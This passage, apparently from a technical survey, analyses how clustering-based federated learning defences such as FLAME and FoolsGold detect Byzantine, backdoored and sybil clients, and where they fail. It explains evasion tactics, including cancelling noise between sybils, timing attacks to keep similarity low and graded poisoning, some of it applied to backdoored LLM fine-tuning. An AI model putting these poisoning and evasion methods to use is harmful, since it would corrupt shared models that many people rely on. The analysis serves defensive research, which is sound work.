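*Federated Learning*, a page from Fraunhofer HHI, where Sattler and Samek worked, describes clustered federated learning as reliably removing Byzantine clients by putting them in different clusters. If the clients form three groups, a single split into two clusters may not separate the Byzantine clients from the benign ones.

Suppose 15 clients form three groups of five. Groups A and B are benign, though their labels partly conflict, and group C is corrupted. If the three groups' gradients have equal lengths and point 120° apart, so that they cancel, the cosine similarity between any two groups is $-0.5$, and splitting off A, B or C is equally good by the algorithm's criterion.

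Sampling error breaks the tie. Suppose the highest similarity becomes $-0.44$ between A and B, $-0.47$ between A and C, and $-0.41$ between B and C. The algorithm then merges B with C and cuts off A. This split is correct in the theorem's sense, since no distribution has clients on both sides. But if the server keeps the larger cluster, it discards five benign clients, and the corrupted share of the average rises from a third to a half. If the noise is equally likely to cut off any of the three groups, the discarded group is benign two times out of three. A second cut would separate all three groups, but the clusters would then be the same size, with five clients each.

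When the gradients are not symmetric, the outcome depends on the lengths of the groups' weighted gradients, where each group's gradient is multiplied by its share of the data. The three weighted gradients sum to zero, so they form a triangle when placed end to end. If their lengths are 3, 4 and 5, the similarity between the first two groups is 0, and the third group has similarities of $-0.6$ and $-0.8$ to them. The algorithm then merges the first two and cuts off the third. For any such triangle, without noise, one cut isolates the group with the longest weighted gradient.

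A single cut therefore isolates the corrupted group only if that group's combined update is larger than either benign group's. If an attacker controls few clients and seeks only a small change to the model, its combined update may not be the largest, and the server then cuts off a benign group.

### One accepted cluster and any number of outliers

Some clustering methods, such as DBSCAN, do not fix the number of groups. DBSCAN looks for dense regions and labels isolated points as noise. *Federated learning with hierarchical clustering of local updates* (2020) considers the noise labels a drawback because it aims to assign every client to a cluster with a suitable model. A filter against corrupted clients, however, is meant to leave some clients out.

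*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) uses a related algorithm, HDBSCAN, to defend against backdoors. In every round the server clusters the clients' models and keeps one cluster. It then shortens any update longer than the median and adds random noise to the averaged model to weaken any backdoor that remains. The defence assumes that fewer than half of the clients are corrupted.

The hdbscan documentation explains that HDBSCAN's core is single linkage, which the two-way split also uses. HDBSCAN normally begins by increasing the distances around isolated points, so that a single stray point cannot connect two clusters. The distance between two points becomes the largest of three numbers: their actual distance and each point's distance to its $m$-th nearest neighbour. FLAME sets $m$ to 1, so the adjustment has no effect, because a point's nearest neighbour is never further away than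 any other point. From the same similarities, FLAME would build the same tree of merges as Sattler and colleagues and differ only in how it cuts the tree.

FLAME accepts exactly one cluster, because it requires a cluster to contain at least $n/2 + 1$ of the $n$ clients, and two clusters cannot both contain more than half. HDBSCAN starts from the full set of clients and works down the cluster tree. When a branch divides, it drops any side below the minimum size, and the larger side continues as the same cluster. This produces nested candidates, each with more than half of the clients. HDBSCAN chooses the candidate with the best stability score, which is higher for clusters that persist over a wide range of distances. FLAME labels all other clients as outliers, however many groups they form, and leaves them out of that round's average.

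This requires more than half of the clients to be benign, and enough of them to resemble each other more than they resemble the corrupted clients. In the example with 15 clients, no group is large enough alone, so FLAME has to accept two groups or all three. The two most similar groups include the corrupted one two times out of three, as before.

FLAME's published algorithm also compares whole models, whereas Sattler and colleagues compare updates. Suppose the current model is $(10, 0)$ and three clients have updates $(0, 1)$, $(0, 3)$ and $(0, -1)$. The first update has a cosine similarity of 1 with the second and $-1$ with the third. The corresponding models are $(10, 1)$, $(10, 3)$ and $(10, -1)$, and these similarities become 0.982 and 0.980. When models are compared, a longer update in the same direction looks about as different as an update in the opposite direction. The argument by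 Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues that enlarging an update does not affect FLAME's distances is true only for angles between updates.

### Several corrupted groups

FLAME's rule is most useful when the corrupted clients form more than one group. An attacker can have some clients send random models as decoys while others plant a backdoor. A method that always makes two clusters may separate out only the decoys and leave the backdoored models with the benign ones, while FLAME can reject both the decoys and the backdoored models.

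Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues also use the pigeonhole principle to argue that if there are at least as many backdoors as clusters, a backdoored model is likely to share a cluster with benign ones. But the principle guarantees only that at least two groups share a cluster. With two backdoors, one benign group and two clusters, those could be the two backdoored groups.

Their experiment gives better support. They trained a model on data from household devices to recognise traffic from infected devices, and corrupted 40 of the 100 clients. The corrupted clients either planted one backdoor together or split into groups to plant two, four or eight. None of the backdoors worked. All the accepted models were benign, and 95.2% of the rejected ones were corrupted, which implies that FLAME rejected about two benign clients along with the 40 corrupted ones.

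Corrupted clients that each add independent noise do not form a group. If five clients do this, one single-linkage cut may remove only one of them, because their updates are nearly at right angles to each other and to the benign updates. FLAME can reject all five in one round. Counting each corrupted client as a separate distribution raises $k$ from 1 to 6, where the theorem's stated limit on $\gamma$ is 0.16.

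### What the minimum size costs

The same rule can reject many benign clients. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, tested FLAME on five image data sets with no attack, and FLAME accepted only 56% to 65% of the clients. On four of the data sets, half of each class's examples went to one group of clients, and the fifth was naturally non-i.i.d.

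With 30 of 100 clients corrupted by an attack designed to distort the average update as much as possible, FLAME classified 78% of clients correctly on CIFAR-10. Dou and colleagues report two error rates that are consistent with this figure only if their labels are swapped. With the labels swapped, FLAME rejected 28% of the benign clients and accepted 9% of the corrupted ones, accepting about 53 clients in total. It accepted about 57 with no attack, and its minimum cluster size was 51. This minimum seems to determine how many clients FLAME keeps more than any natural boundary in the data does.

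Rejecting benign clients need not do much harm. When Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues trained with only benign clients, FLAME needed on average 1.67 extra rounds to reach 99% of the accuracy without a defence. But these rejections make the filter poor evidence that a particular client is corrupted. Against a backdoor attack designed to stay close to the benign models, only 22% of the models that FLAME rejected on Reddit posts were corrupted, 24% on CIFAR-10 and 60% on the device data. (The paper calls this a true positive rate, but it divides by the number of rejected models, so the usual name is precision.)

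Results are worse when the corrupted clients resemble each other more than the benign ones do. In *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), ten clients fine-tuned large language models together, and up to four of them planted a backdoor. The benign clients' updates were scattered, while the corrupted clients' shared goal made their updates very similar. Across five backdoor attacks, FLAME caught between 7.5% and 31% of the corrupted clients and rejected about half of the benign ones. When there are four corrupted clients, they merge early in the tree, and any two benign clients then bring their cluster to the required six.

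The minimum cluster size is not the only cause. Chen and colleagues kept HDBSCAN and the same minimum size but clustered the clients by their positions in a graph that links similar updates. On the same task, they caught 95.5% of the corrupted clients and rejected 2.3% of the benign ones. Clients with scattered updates can look alike in such a graph because each has few close neighbours.

An attacker can also prevent any gap from forming. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues corrupted 80 of 200 clients, giving each a different share of poisoned data, between 5% and 20%. The resulting models filled the space between the benign models and the strongly corrupted ones. With the clustering step alone, the backdoor worked every time. That step accepted all 80 corrupted clients but, according to the reported rates, only about 40 of the 120 benign ones. The full defence, which also shortens updates and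 adds noise, still accepted most of the corrupted clients, but the backdoor never worked, so the protection came from those two additional steps.

Later methods try to define the boundary differently. *Fedward* (2023) criticises FLAME for setting no limit on the distance between benign and corrupted models, and uses OPTICS, another density-based algorithm, with an adaptive limit. *FL-CLEANER* (2025) clusters reconstruction errors instead, and produces one cluster or two depending on whether it detects corrupted updates. *EnCAgg* (2026) uses DBSCAN with a radius that depends on a preset coefficient, which determines the two known benign clients used as references. It relies on benign updates being scattered and coordinated corrupted updates being close together. DBSCAN may then label even known benign clients as noise, and it does not mark any cluster as benign, so the server needs a few clients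 it already trusts.

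## Deciding which cluster is corrupted

Suppose ten clients train a digit classifier on similar images, and six of them label a certain shape as 1 while the other four label it as 7. Either the six are benign and the four are flipping labels, or the reverse. All ten updates are the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only the updates picks the wrong cluster in one of them.

The server needs an assumption from outside the updates to decide which group is corrupted. It could assume, for example, that most clients are benign, or that corrupted clients send unusually similar updates. These two assumptions can lead it to label opposite groups as corrupted from the same similarity matrix.

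### From different to corrupted

The usual argument for treating a cluster as corrupted has four premises, and each is open to objection.

- *Benign clients send similar updates and so form one group.* Tao, Yang and Kulkarni (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Clustered Federated Learning*, start from the opposite assumption. Their benign clients form several groups with different learning tasks, and Byzantine clients can attack any of them. Even benign clients with the same task may not look alike. *MUDGUARD* (2022), another clustering defence, rejects cosine similarity for converged models because even clients that follow the protocol then send updates in different directions.
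- *Corrupted clients send updates that point elsewhere.* A client that plants a backdoor may not, because a large model can learn the trigger without getting worse at anything else.
- *The algorithm separates the benign clients from the corrupted ones.* With three or more groups, one cut may instead separate a benign group from everyone else.
- *The server can tell which side is benign.* Nothing in the angles supports this, as the ten clients show.

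### Separation without a verdict

Sattler and colleagues' original method does not need the last premise. It trains a separate model for each group after a split, so clients that flip labels no longer affect the other clients' models, and the server does not have to decide whose labels are right.

In *On the Byzantine Robustness of Clustered Federated Learning*, Sattler, Müller, Wiegand and Samek (2020) found in tests that clustered federated learning, without modification, reliably detected Byzantine clients and removed them from training. Fraunhofer HHI describes Byzantine clients as behaving unpredictably or trying to disturb training, with or without a particular aim. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks with Limited Byzantine Clients in Clustered Federated Learning*, Vo, Ma and colleagues (2025) still called the robustness of clustered schemes largely unexplored.

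A new client can also find its cluster even if no one has decided which cluster is corrupted. The server stores the updates that clients sent just before each split. At each split it reaches, the new client trains briefly from the model at that split and joins the side with the stored update most similar to its own. A new client with correct labels should end up with the benign clients, and one with flipped labels should end up with the other label flippers.

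A user who has no labelled data and only wants to use the finished model cannot be assigned to a cluster this way, so the server has to choose a model for them. The server also has to decide which cluster is corrupted before it can ban the corrupted clients.

### The majority rule

The simplest rule is to treat the largest cluster as benign. Li and colleagues tested a clustering defence that applies this rule in every round, averaging only the larger of two groups. This per-round filter differs in several ways from the method in the 2020 study, though later papers often credit it to that study. For example, *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) cites the study for "clustering" in a list of robust ways to combine updates.

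| | Original method | Per-round filter |
|---|---|---|
| When it clusters | Once the shared model has settled | Every round, from the first |
| Linkage | Single | Average |
| Number of groups | Depends on the stopping tests | Always two |
| Clients outside the largest group | Train their own model | Have no effect on that round's average |
| Who is benign? | No verdict | The larger group |

The success reported in 2020 is therefore not direct evidence that the filter works, and the filter's failures do not show that the original method fails.

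The per-round filter always divides the clients, whereas the original method stops if every client's update becomes short. Sattler and colleagues tested this stopping rule on MNIST with two clients over 1,000 rounds. When one client had the digits 0 to 4 and the other had 5 to 9, both updates shrank towards zero, so there was no reason to split. When the clients instead disagreed about two labels, the longer update stopped shrinking and even grew. The filter would have separated the clients in both cases.

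Li and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with 5 of 20 clients corrupted. On i.i.d. data without an attack, accuracy was 80.15% with the filter and 80.19% with plain averaging. Against label flipping, the filter raised accuracy from 69% to 76%. It helped most against the "A Little Is Enough" attack when clients sent a single gradient per round, where accuracy was 10% with plain averaging and 77% with the filter.

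With ordinary local training, however, random noise, sign flipping and strong inner product manipulation all reduced accuracy with the filter to 10%, the same as with plain averaging. The filter must have accepted corrupted updates at some point, because averaging only benign updates would have given about 80%. Training lasted 600 rounds, and accepting one very long update in any of them can ruin the model.

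#### When the majority is not benign

Even if most clients are benign, most of those in a given round may not be. Suppose that 30 of 100 clients are corrupted and the server picks 10 at random each round. The chance that at least six of the ten are corrupted is

$$\sum_{j=6}^{10} \frac{\binom{30}{j}\binom{70}{10-j}}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx 0.039.$$

About one round in 26 has a corrupted majority, so the chance of at least one such round in 100 is 98%. In another 10% of rounds, exactly half the clients are corrupted.

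The largest cluster can be corrupted even when most clients are benign. If 40 corrupted clients form one cluster and 60 benign clients split into two clusters of 30, the corrupted cluster is the largest.

A method can also use the majority to identify corrupted clients without clustering. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Machine Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging* (2019) measures how similar each client's update is to the server's average and looks for unusual values. Unusually high similarities can be as suspicious as low ones, because a faulty client with a very large update pulls the average towards itself, which brings its own similarity close to 1 and leaves the benign clients with lower values. The method compares the mean similarity with the median to decide whether high or low values are suspicious. If the mean is below the median, most of the corrupted clients probably have low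 similarities.

If more than half the clients are benign, the median similarity must lie between the lowest and highest benign values. The paper goes further and argues that the median must belong to a benign client, which is not quite right. For example, if three benign clients have similarities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 and two corrupted ones have 0.5 and 0.6, the median is 0.5, which belongs to a corrupted client.

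According to the 2025 version of *MUDGUARD*, most defences are robust only when most clients are honest, and two that avoid this assumption need a data set at the server. The method in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) uses trusted data and can work with a single benign client.

### Similarity as a sign of collusion

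If anyone can create new clients, the majority cluster may be the corrupted one, because an attacker can register hundreds of accounts, known as sybils, and outnumber the benign clients. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) designed a defence called FoolsGold for this situation. They reason that the sybils' updates should be more alike, because sybils share one goal while benign clients have different data. FoolsGold therefore reduces the weight of clients whose updates are very similar.

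Their demonstration of the threat uses no defence. It has ten benign clients, each with all the MNIST images of one digit, and attackers with images of 1s labelled as 7s.

| | No attacker | One attacker | Two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 1s | 96.5% | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| 1s classified as 7s | 0.0% | 35.9% | 96.2% |
| Accuracy on other digits | 90.2% | 89.4% | 88.8% |

Only two of the twelve clients are attackers, but just one benign client has any examples of the digit 1, so the attackers outnumber the benign clients two to one on that digit.

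The majority rule is a poor fit here because the benign clients are not alike. The model is a softmax classifier with one layer, simple enough to work out the similarities at the start of training, when it gives every digit a probability of 0.1. If two clients each use a single label, the cosine similarity of their gradients is

$$\cos(\nabla r_i, \nabla r_j) = \begin{cases} \cos(\bar x_i, \bar x_j) & \text{if their labels match} \\ -\tfrac{1}{9}\cos(\bar x_i, \bar x_j) & \text{if their labels differ,} \end{cases}$$

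where $\bar x_i$ is the average image of client $i$. The two attackers have a similarity of about 1, and every pair of benign clients has a slightly negative similarity. The attackers also have a positive similarity to the benign client with real 7s, because they share its label and pixel values are never negative. A clustering algorithm would merge the two attackers first and might then add this client to them.

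#### How FoolsGold sets the weights

The server adds up all the updates that client $i$ has sent so far, $H_i = \sum_t \Delta_{i,t}$, and computes the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ of every two sums. Adding updates makes a shared goal easier to see, because the common part of the updates grows with the number of rounds $T$ while independent errors grow only with $\sqrt{T}$. If two clients have the same true gradient in every round and relative noise $\gamma$, their similarity in high dimensions is about

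$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma^2/T}.$$

For $\gamma = 3$, this is 0.1 after one round and 0.92 after 100. The same formula applies to benign clients with the same data distribution, so using the history also makes them look more like colluders.

FoolsGold then turns the similarities into weights in four steps:

1. For each client it finds the highest similarity to any other client, $v_i = \max_j c_{ij}$.
2. It "pardons" clients that merely resemble a more suspicious client. If $v_j > v_i$, it multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$ when computing the weight of client $i$.
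3. It sets $\alpha_i = 1 - \max_j c_{ij}$ and divides all these values by the largest, so that at least one client has a value of 1.
4. It replaces $\alpha_i$ with $\kappa\big(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\big)$, cut off at 0 and 1.

With $\kappa = 1$, as in the experiments, the last step gives full weight to clients with values above 0.62 and no weight to those with values below 0.38.

For example, suppose that A and B are sybils with a similarity of 0.95, and C is a benign client with a similarity of 0.7 to each of them. Pardoning reduces C's similarity to the sybils to $0.7 \cdot 0.7/0.95 = 0.52$.

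| Client | Highest similarity | After pardoning | Value after step 3 | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

Without pardoning, C would have a value of 0.33 after the third step and a final weight of 0.

#### Results and failures

Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on digits, faces, network traffic and product reviews. It kept accuracy high and stopped most of the attacks, including one in which 990 sybils joined 10 benign clients. Without the final step, the sybils in that attack each kept a small weight and together overwhelmed the benign clients. Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several updates, failed when more than a third of the clients were sybils, even though the server supplied their number.

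These main tests did not use the history of updates, although it is central to the design. In a separate test, five sybils mixed correct examples into their data and computed each update from a single example, which made their updates noisy. Here, using the history stopped attacks that succeeded without it.

FoolsGold did worst against a lone attacker, because there was no second attacker with similar updates. On the network traffic data, it even penalised a benign client as if it were colluding with the attacker. Fung and colleagues suggest combining FoolsGold with Multi-Krum, and the combination stopped a lone attacker and five sybils at the same time. But Multi-Krum had to be set for one lone attacker, so the server again had to know the number of corrupted clients.

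Benign clients with similar data are less clearly a problem. Fung and colleagues varied how much the data of ten benign clients overlapped and, separately, how much the data of five sybils overlapped, from no shared classes to random samples of all classes. The attack succeeded on less than 1% of targets in every combination. Random sampling kept the benign updates varied enough, and the false labels made the sybils' updates even more alike.

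With a lone attacker among similar benign clients, the same formulas remove the wrong clients. Suppose nine benign clients have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and one corrupted client has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. After the third step, each benign client has a value of 0.10 and the corrupted client has a value of 1, so the final weights are 0 for the benign clients and 1 for the corrupted one. The majority rule would remove the corrupted client here, but with 990 sybils and 10 benign clients it would keep the sybils.

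In this example, the benign clients lose all their weight once their similarity to each other exceeds about 0.63. This happens because some clients are more similar than others. If all ten were equally similar, FoolsGold would give each of them full weight, since the third step measures them against the least similar client.

Sybils can also make themselves look different from each other. If two sybils want to send $a$, one can send $a + \zeta$ and the other $a - \zeta$, where $\zeta$ is random noise. The noise cancels when the server adds the updates, but if $\zeta$ is as long as $a$, the sybils' similarity is 0. This attack succeeded on MNIST when FoolsGold compared all the parameters, many of which belong to pixels that are always black. It failed when FoolsGold compared fewer than a tenth of them, chosen for their influence on the output. Comparing only 1% began to lower accuracy, because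 benign clients then appeared to collude.

Sybils that know the defence can also calculate their own similarity and send harmful updates only while it is low. In the MNIST test, FoolsGold still caught pairs that let their similarity rise above 0.27. Pairs that kept it below 0.01 escaped detection, but they attacked so rarely that the attacker needed at least ten sybils for every benign client with data on the attacked digit.

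### When corruption is rare

The majority rule is safest when few clients are corrupted, but the separation theorem stops applying in that case. At a stationary point the weighted gradients sum to zero, so when the corrupted group is small, the benign clients' gradients are shorter than the corrupted clients'. Sampling error does not shrink with the benign gradients, so the benign clients' noise rises relative to their gradients.

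Suppose that all benign clients have the same true gradient $g_b$, that all corrupted clients have the same gradient $g_c$ of length 1, and that every client has sampling error of length 0.1. If all clients have equally many examples and a share $p$ of them is corrupted, then

$$(1-p)\,g_b + p\,g_c = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \|g_b\| = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With 20% of clients corrupted, the benign gradients have length 0.25 and relative noise $\gamma = 0.1/0.25 = 0.4$, within the limit for two distributions. With 5% corrupted, their length is 0.053 and $\gamma$ is 1.9, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply, because it requires $\gamma < 1$.

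The clients may still be easy to separate. If the errors are independent and the model has many parameters, the cosine similarity averages about $1/(1+\gamma^2)$ between two benign clients and about $-1/\sqrt{(1+\gamma^2)(1+0.1^2)}$ between a benign and a corrupted client.

| Corrupted share | Length of benign gradient | Benign $\gamma$ | Two benign clients | Benign and corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
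| 20% | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.86 | −0.92 |
| 5% | 0.053 | 1.9 | 0.22 | −0.46 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 9.9 | 0.01 | −0.10 |

As $\gamma$ grows, the cosine similarity between benign clients' updates shrinks like $1/\gamma^2$, but the negative similarity between benign and corrupted clients' updates shrinks in magnitude only like $1/\gamma$. When 1% of clients are corrupted, the benign updates have almost nothing in common except that they point away from the corrupted ones.

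Whether a server could see this depends on how much individual similarities vary around these averages. For random errors in $d$ dimensions, the variation is about $1/\sqrt d$. With 10,000 dimensions that is 0.01, which would leave the 1% case detectable. With 100 dimensions it is 0.1, about as large as the difference between 0.01 and $-0.10$. A real model may have far fewer relevant dimensions than parameters.

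The server's check on splits could also prevent the separation. With 5% of clients corrupted and $\alpha_{cross} = -0.46$, the server accepts a split only if $\gamma_{max}$ is below $\sqrt{1.46/2} = 0.85$. The true $\gamma_{max}$ is 1.9, so a server that knew this value would reject a split that is probably correct.

Rare corruption of this kind also tends to do less damage. When 5% of clients are corrupted, the benign clients' true gradient is only half as long as their sampling error, so with their limited data they can detect little room to improve the shared model for themselves. But the corrupted share has to be measured among clients with data on the attacked class. In the MNIST demonstration, the two attackers were 17% of all clients but 67% of those with images of 1s.

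### Misjudging the number of corrupted clients

Many defences require the server to estimate the number of corrupted clients. Chen, Zhang and Huang studied what happens when this estimate, $\hat f$, differs from the true number, $f$. One of their examples is the trimmed mean, which sorts the values of each parameter across clients, drops the $\hat f$ largest and the $\hat f$ smallest, and averages the rest. If five clients send huge values and the server drops only the four largest, the fifth remains in the average and can shift it by any amount. They prove that underestimating $f$ can make training diverge.

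Overestimating the number of corrupted clients also does harm, because of the ambiguity that the ten digit-labelling clients illustrate. In their definition, a rule is robust to $\hat f$ corrupted clients if its output stays close to the mean of every set of $n - \hat f$ clients, where $n$ is the total number of clients. The squared error can be at most a constant $\kappa$ (unrelated to the one in FoolsGold) times the variance within the set.

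With 16 clients and $\hat f = 4$, suppose twelve clients send 0 and four send $-1$. The twelve have no variance, so the rule must output exactly 0 and ignore the other four. This is correct if those four are corrupted, but if all sixteen are benign, the correct output is $-0.25$. A rule that is safe in the first case must therefore make an error of 0.25 in the second.

The squared error is $0.0625$ and the variance of all sixteen values is $0.1875$, so $\kappa$ must be at least $1/3$. In general, the lower bound is

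$$\kappa \ge \frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f},$$

and Chen, Zhang and Huang show that some rules come within a constant factor of it. With 16 clients of which 4 are corrupted, the bound is 0.5 for the correct estimate and 1.4 for $\hat f = 7$. The resulting error in training is proportional to this bound and to how much the benign clients' gradients differ, so overestimating costs most when benign data are most varied.

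The tests of the trimmed mean used CIFAR-10 with 16 clients. The corrupted clients sent random noise with a variance of 5. A smaller Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ means more label skew.

| Corrupted clients | Estimate $\hat f$ | Accuracy, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Accuracy, $\alpha = 1$ | Accuracy, $\alpha = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 65.6% | 78.8% | 80.2% |
| 0 | 4 | 48.5% | 76.8% | 77.9% |
| 0 | 7 | 43.4% | 75.0% | 77.9% |
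| 4 | 3 | 11.5% | 24.0% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 4 | 54.6% | 74.2% | 75.8% |
| 4 | 5 | 49.8% | 73.5% | 75.8% |
| 4 | 7 | 43.7% | 72.5% | 74.0% |

With four corrupted clients, underestimating their number $f$ by one lowered accuracy by 43 to 50 percentage points, while overestimating it by one lowered accuracy by less than 5. The gap would probably be smaller for an attack with less extreme values, since an update that escaped trimming would do less harm. For a server that doesn't know $f$, a high estimate is safer if the benign clients' data are fairly similar. At $\alpha = 0.1$, however, assuming seven corrupted clients when there were none lowered accuracy by 22 points.

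The per-round filter does not take $\hat f$ as an input. The clustering determines how many clients it discards, which can be up to half when there are two clusters. Li and colleagues note that the filter has no theoretical guarantee of robustness, so the bound does not apply to it directly. But the same choice arises when twelve clients agree and four do not, and the filter always discards the four.

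## When in training the angles are informative

The separation theorem applies at a stationary point, where the clients' gradients cancel. Training starts far from any such point, and the gradients change direction as training approaches one. A similarity of 0.5 between two clients can therefore mean something different in the second round than in the fiftieth.

### The direction all clients share

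An untrained digit classifier gets most images wrong. Early in training, every client's updates improve it in much the same way, even those from a client that labels 1s as 7s, because most of what the model has to learn is the same for all of them. This shared part of the updates hides the difference in labels until the model has learned what the clients have in common.

Suppose that four fifths of the clients are benign and send the update $(s, 0.25)$, while the corrupted fifth send $(s, -1)$. The first number is the improvement they all want, and the second is what they disagree about. The disagreement cancels in the mean, because $0.8 \cdot 0.25 = 0.2 \cdot 1$, so the average update is $(s, 0)$ and training nears a stationary point as $s$ shrinks. The cosine similarity of a benign and a corrupted client is

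$$\frac{s^2 - 0.25}{\sqrt{s^2 + 0.0625}\,\sqrt{s^2+1}},$$

which is 0.83 at $s = 2$, 0 at $s = 0.5$ and $-1$ at $s = 0$. The clients disagree by the same amount throughout.

Without sampling error, the benign updates would be identical, and a server could separate the clients even at $s = 2$. In the next table, every update has an independent error of length 0.25, and the model has many parameters.

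| $s$ | Two benign clients | Benign and corrupted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 1.19 |

The updates of a benign and a corrupted client have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 at $s = 1$, and so do those of two benign clients at $s = 0$. A fixed threshold would therefore misjudge one of these pairs. Clustering avoids this problem because it compares similarities from the same round, and the difference in similarity between the two kinds of pair grows as $s$ falls.

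Sattler and colleagues measured this growth in their label-swapping test, with 100 examples per client on MNIST and 1,500 on CIFAR-10. They computed the separation gap after each of the first 50 rounds, and it rose steadily on both data sets. When they compared updates, the two-way split was correct after about 10 rounds, so the split can be correct before the model has fully converged. But a filter that started in the first round would have had no positive gap to use for about ten rounds in this test, where the clients' data differed only in the swapped labels.

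The delay also occurs outside image classification. In *FedPref* (2025), clients learned to control a simulated lunar lander, and different groups of clients gave different weights to several objectives. After 5 of 28 rounds, the algorithm still had all clients in one cluster. By round 14 it had separated some groups but not others, and which groups remained together varied from run to run. In the run the paper illustrates, the clusters were correct by the end of round 16.

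Some kinds of corruption show up in the angles earlier than others. In *MUDGUARD*'s tests, clients that sent pure random noise stood out from the first round. Clients that trained on flipped labels did not stand out at first, because their models had not yet fitted the false labels. Their updates resembled the benign ones, so the server sometimes put both in the same cluster.

The shared direction can also fade quickly. Charles, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning*, trained models on data that included handwriting split by writer and forum posts split by author. The average similarity between the clients' updates was close to zero after a few rounds of federated averaging, but it stayed further from zero when each client sent a single gradient.

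Training can still progress when client updates are almost at right angles to each other. If 50 updates of length 1 have an average pairwise similarity of 0.02, each contains a common part of length 0.14 and an individual part of length 0.99. Averaging keeps the common part and shrinks the individual parts to about 0.14, so half of the squared length of the average is shared improvement. This shared improvement is hard to detect by comparing one pair of clients at a time.

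### Two tests of length

A server cannot determine from angles alone whether the clients need different models. If $n$ updates of equal length cancel exactly, their average pairwise cosine similarity is $-1/(n-1)$, or $-1$ for two clients, whatever the reason they cancel. More generally, if two equally weighted updates each have length $L$ and their average has length $A$, their similarity is $2A^2/L^2 - 1$. When the average is a tenth as long as the updates, the similarity is $-0.98$, whether the updates have length 1 or 0.001.

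This is why Sattler and colleagues let the server split a cluster $c$ only if the average update is short and at least one client's update is long:

$$\Big\|\sum_{i \in c} \frac{n_i}{n_c}\,\Delta_i\Big\| < \varepsilon_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{i \in c}\|\Delta_i\| > \varepsilon_2,$$

where $n_c$ is the number of examples in the cluster. In the example above the average update has length $s$, so with $\varepsilon_1 = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 0.5$ the server waits until $s$ is below 0.1. By then the similarity between benign and corrupted clients, without sampling error, is below $-0.88$.

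Their MNIST experiment with two clients shows why the second test is needed. The average update shrank towards zero both when the clients held different digits and when their labels conflicted, so the first test alone would have allowed a split in both cases. Only the length of the individual updates distinguished the two cases.

This is the best evidence that the method can keep benign clients with label skew in the same cluster. But it is an easy case, with only two clients, a task that one network can learn completely, and far more rounds than in most experiments. Passing both tests also does not indicate corruption, since the benign clients with news articles on different topics would pass them too.

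The thresholds are hard to set because the length of an update depends on the learning rate, the number of local steps and the amount of data. *Federated brain tumor segmentation* (2024) drops both tests for this reason. Its hospitals hold very unequal amounts of data and send updates of very different lengths, so the server splits the clusters at rounds fixed in advance. Congruent clients then lose their protection, because the split happens whether or not it is needed.

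*Unsupervised Clustered Federated Learning in Complex Multi-source Acoustic Environments* (Nelus, Glitza and Martin, 2021) kept the tests but changed the second one. Its clients were microphones in a simulated flat, and the clusters were supposed to form around the people speaking. The server divided the length of the average update by that of the longest and allowed a split if the ratio was at most 0.84. Dividing makes the test independent of scale, but scale distinguished the two versions of the MNIST check. If 20 congruent clients send only independent noise of equal length, the ratio is about $1/\sqrt{20} = 0.22$, which easily passes this test.

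Nelus and colleagues added a rule that ends the procedure after a few rounds without a new split, because updates diverge when clients with congruent data train together for too long. The server still made more than two clusters in 79 of 200 runs with two speakers, and more than four in 182 of 200 runs with four. They regard the additional clusters as useful because some covered places where several voices mix, but the clusters would be false alarms for a server looking for corrupted clients.

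### Choosing the round without thresholds

Later methods try to find a good time to cluster automatically, and most cluster earlier. Zuziak and colleagues cluster once, at the first sign that the shared model is converging. *One-Shot Clustering for Federated Learning* (2025), an earlier version of that work, describes the signal, a "clustering temperature" that the server computes from the cosine distances between gradients. The temperature should rise at the start of training and then fall, and the first fall triggers clustering.

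*FLUX* (2025) reports that, on three image data sets, clustering too early gave poor groups and clustering too late left the groups little time to train their own models. It recommends waiting at least three rounds but no longer than 80% of training. Because it clusters clients by descriptions of their data, three rounds may not be enough when clustering by the angles between updates.

A server can also avoid the shared stationary point by comparing updates before any joint training. In *FedDAG* (2026), each client first trains alone for two rounds of ten steps, and the server compares the resulting updates. Clients that train alone move toward their own best parameters, so their differences show sooner. But clients with different digits also move in different directions, even when one model could serve them all. Sattler and colleagues raise a similar objection to an earlier method that required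 deciding after the first round whether to cluster.

At every step, Werner and colleagues compare the clients' gradients at each client's personal model. Client $i$ sends its model to all the others, and they return their gradients at that model. It then averages the gradients closest to its own. As client $i$ approaches its own optimum, the gradients from clients with the same distribution become short, while those from clients with a conflicting distribution stay long. The distance between gradients can separate the two groups there, although the angles between the short gradients are mostly noise. The method requires a lot of communication, since with 100 clients each step uses 9,900 gradients from other clients.

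### When benign updates shrink to noise

Waiting for convergence makes a conflict between groups of clients easier to detect. But if all the clients are congruent, waiting makes them look less alike, because sampling error makes up more of each update as the true gradient shrinks. With sampling errors of length 0.2 and many parameters, the cosine similarity of two clients with the same distribution falls from about 0.96 to 0.01 as their true gradient shrinks from length 1 to 0.02.

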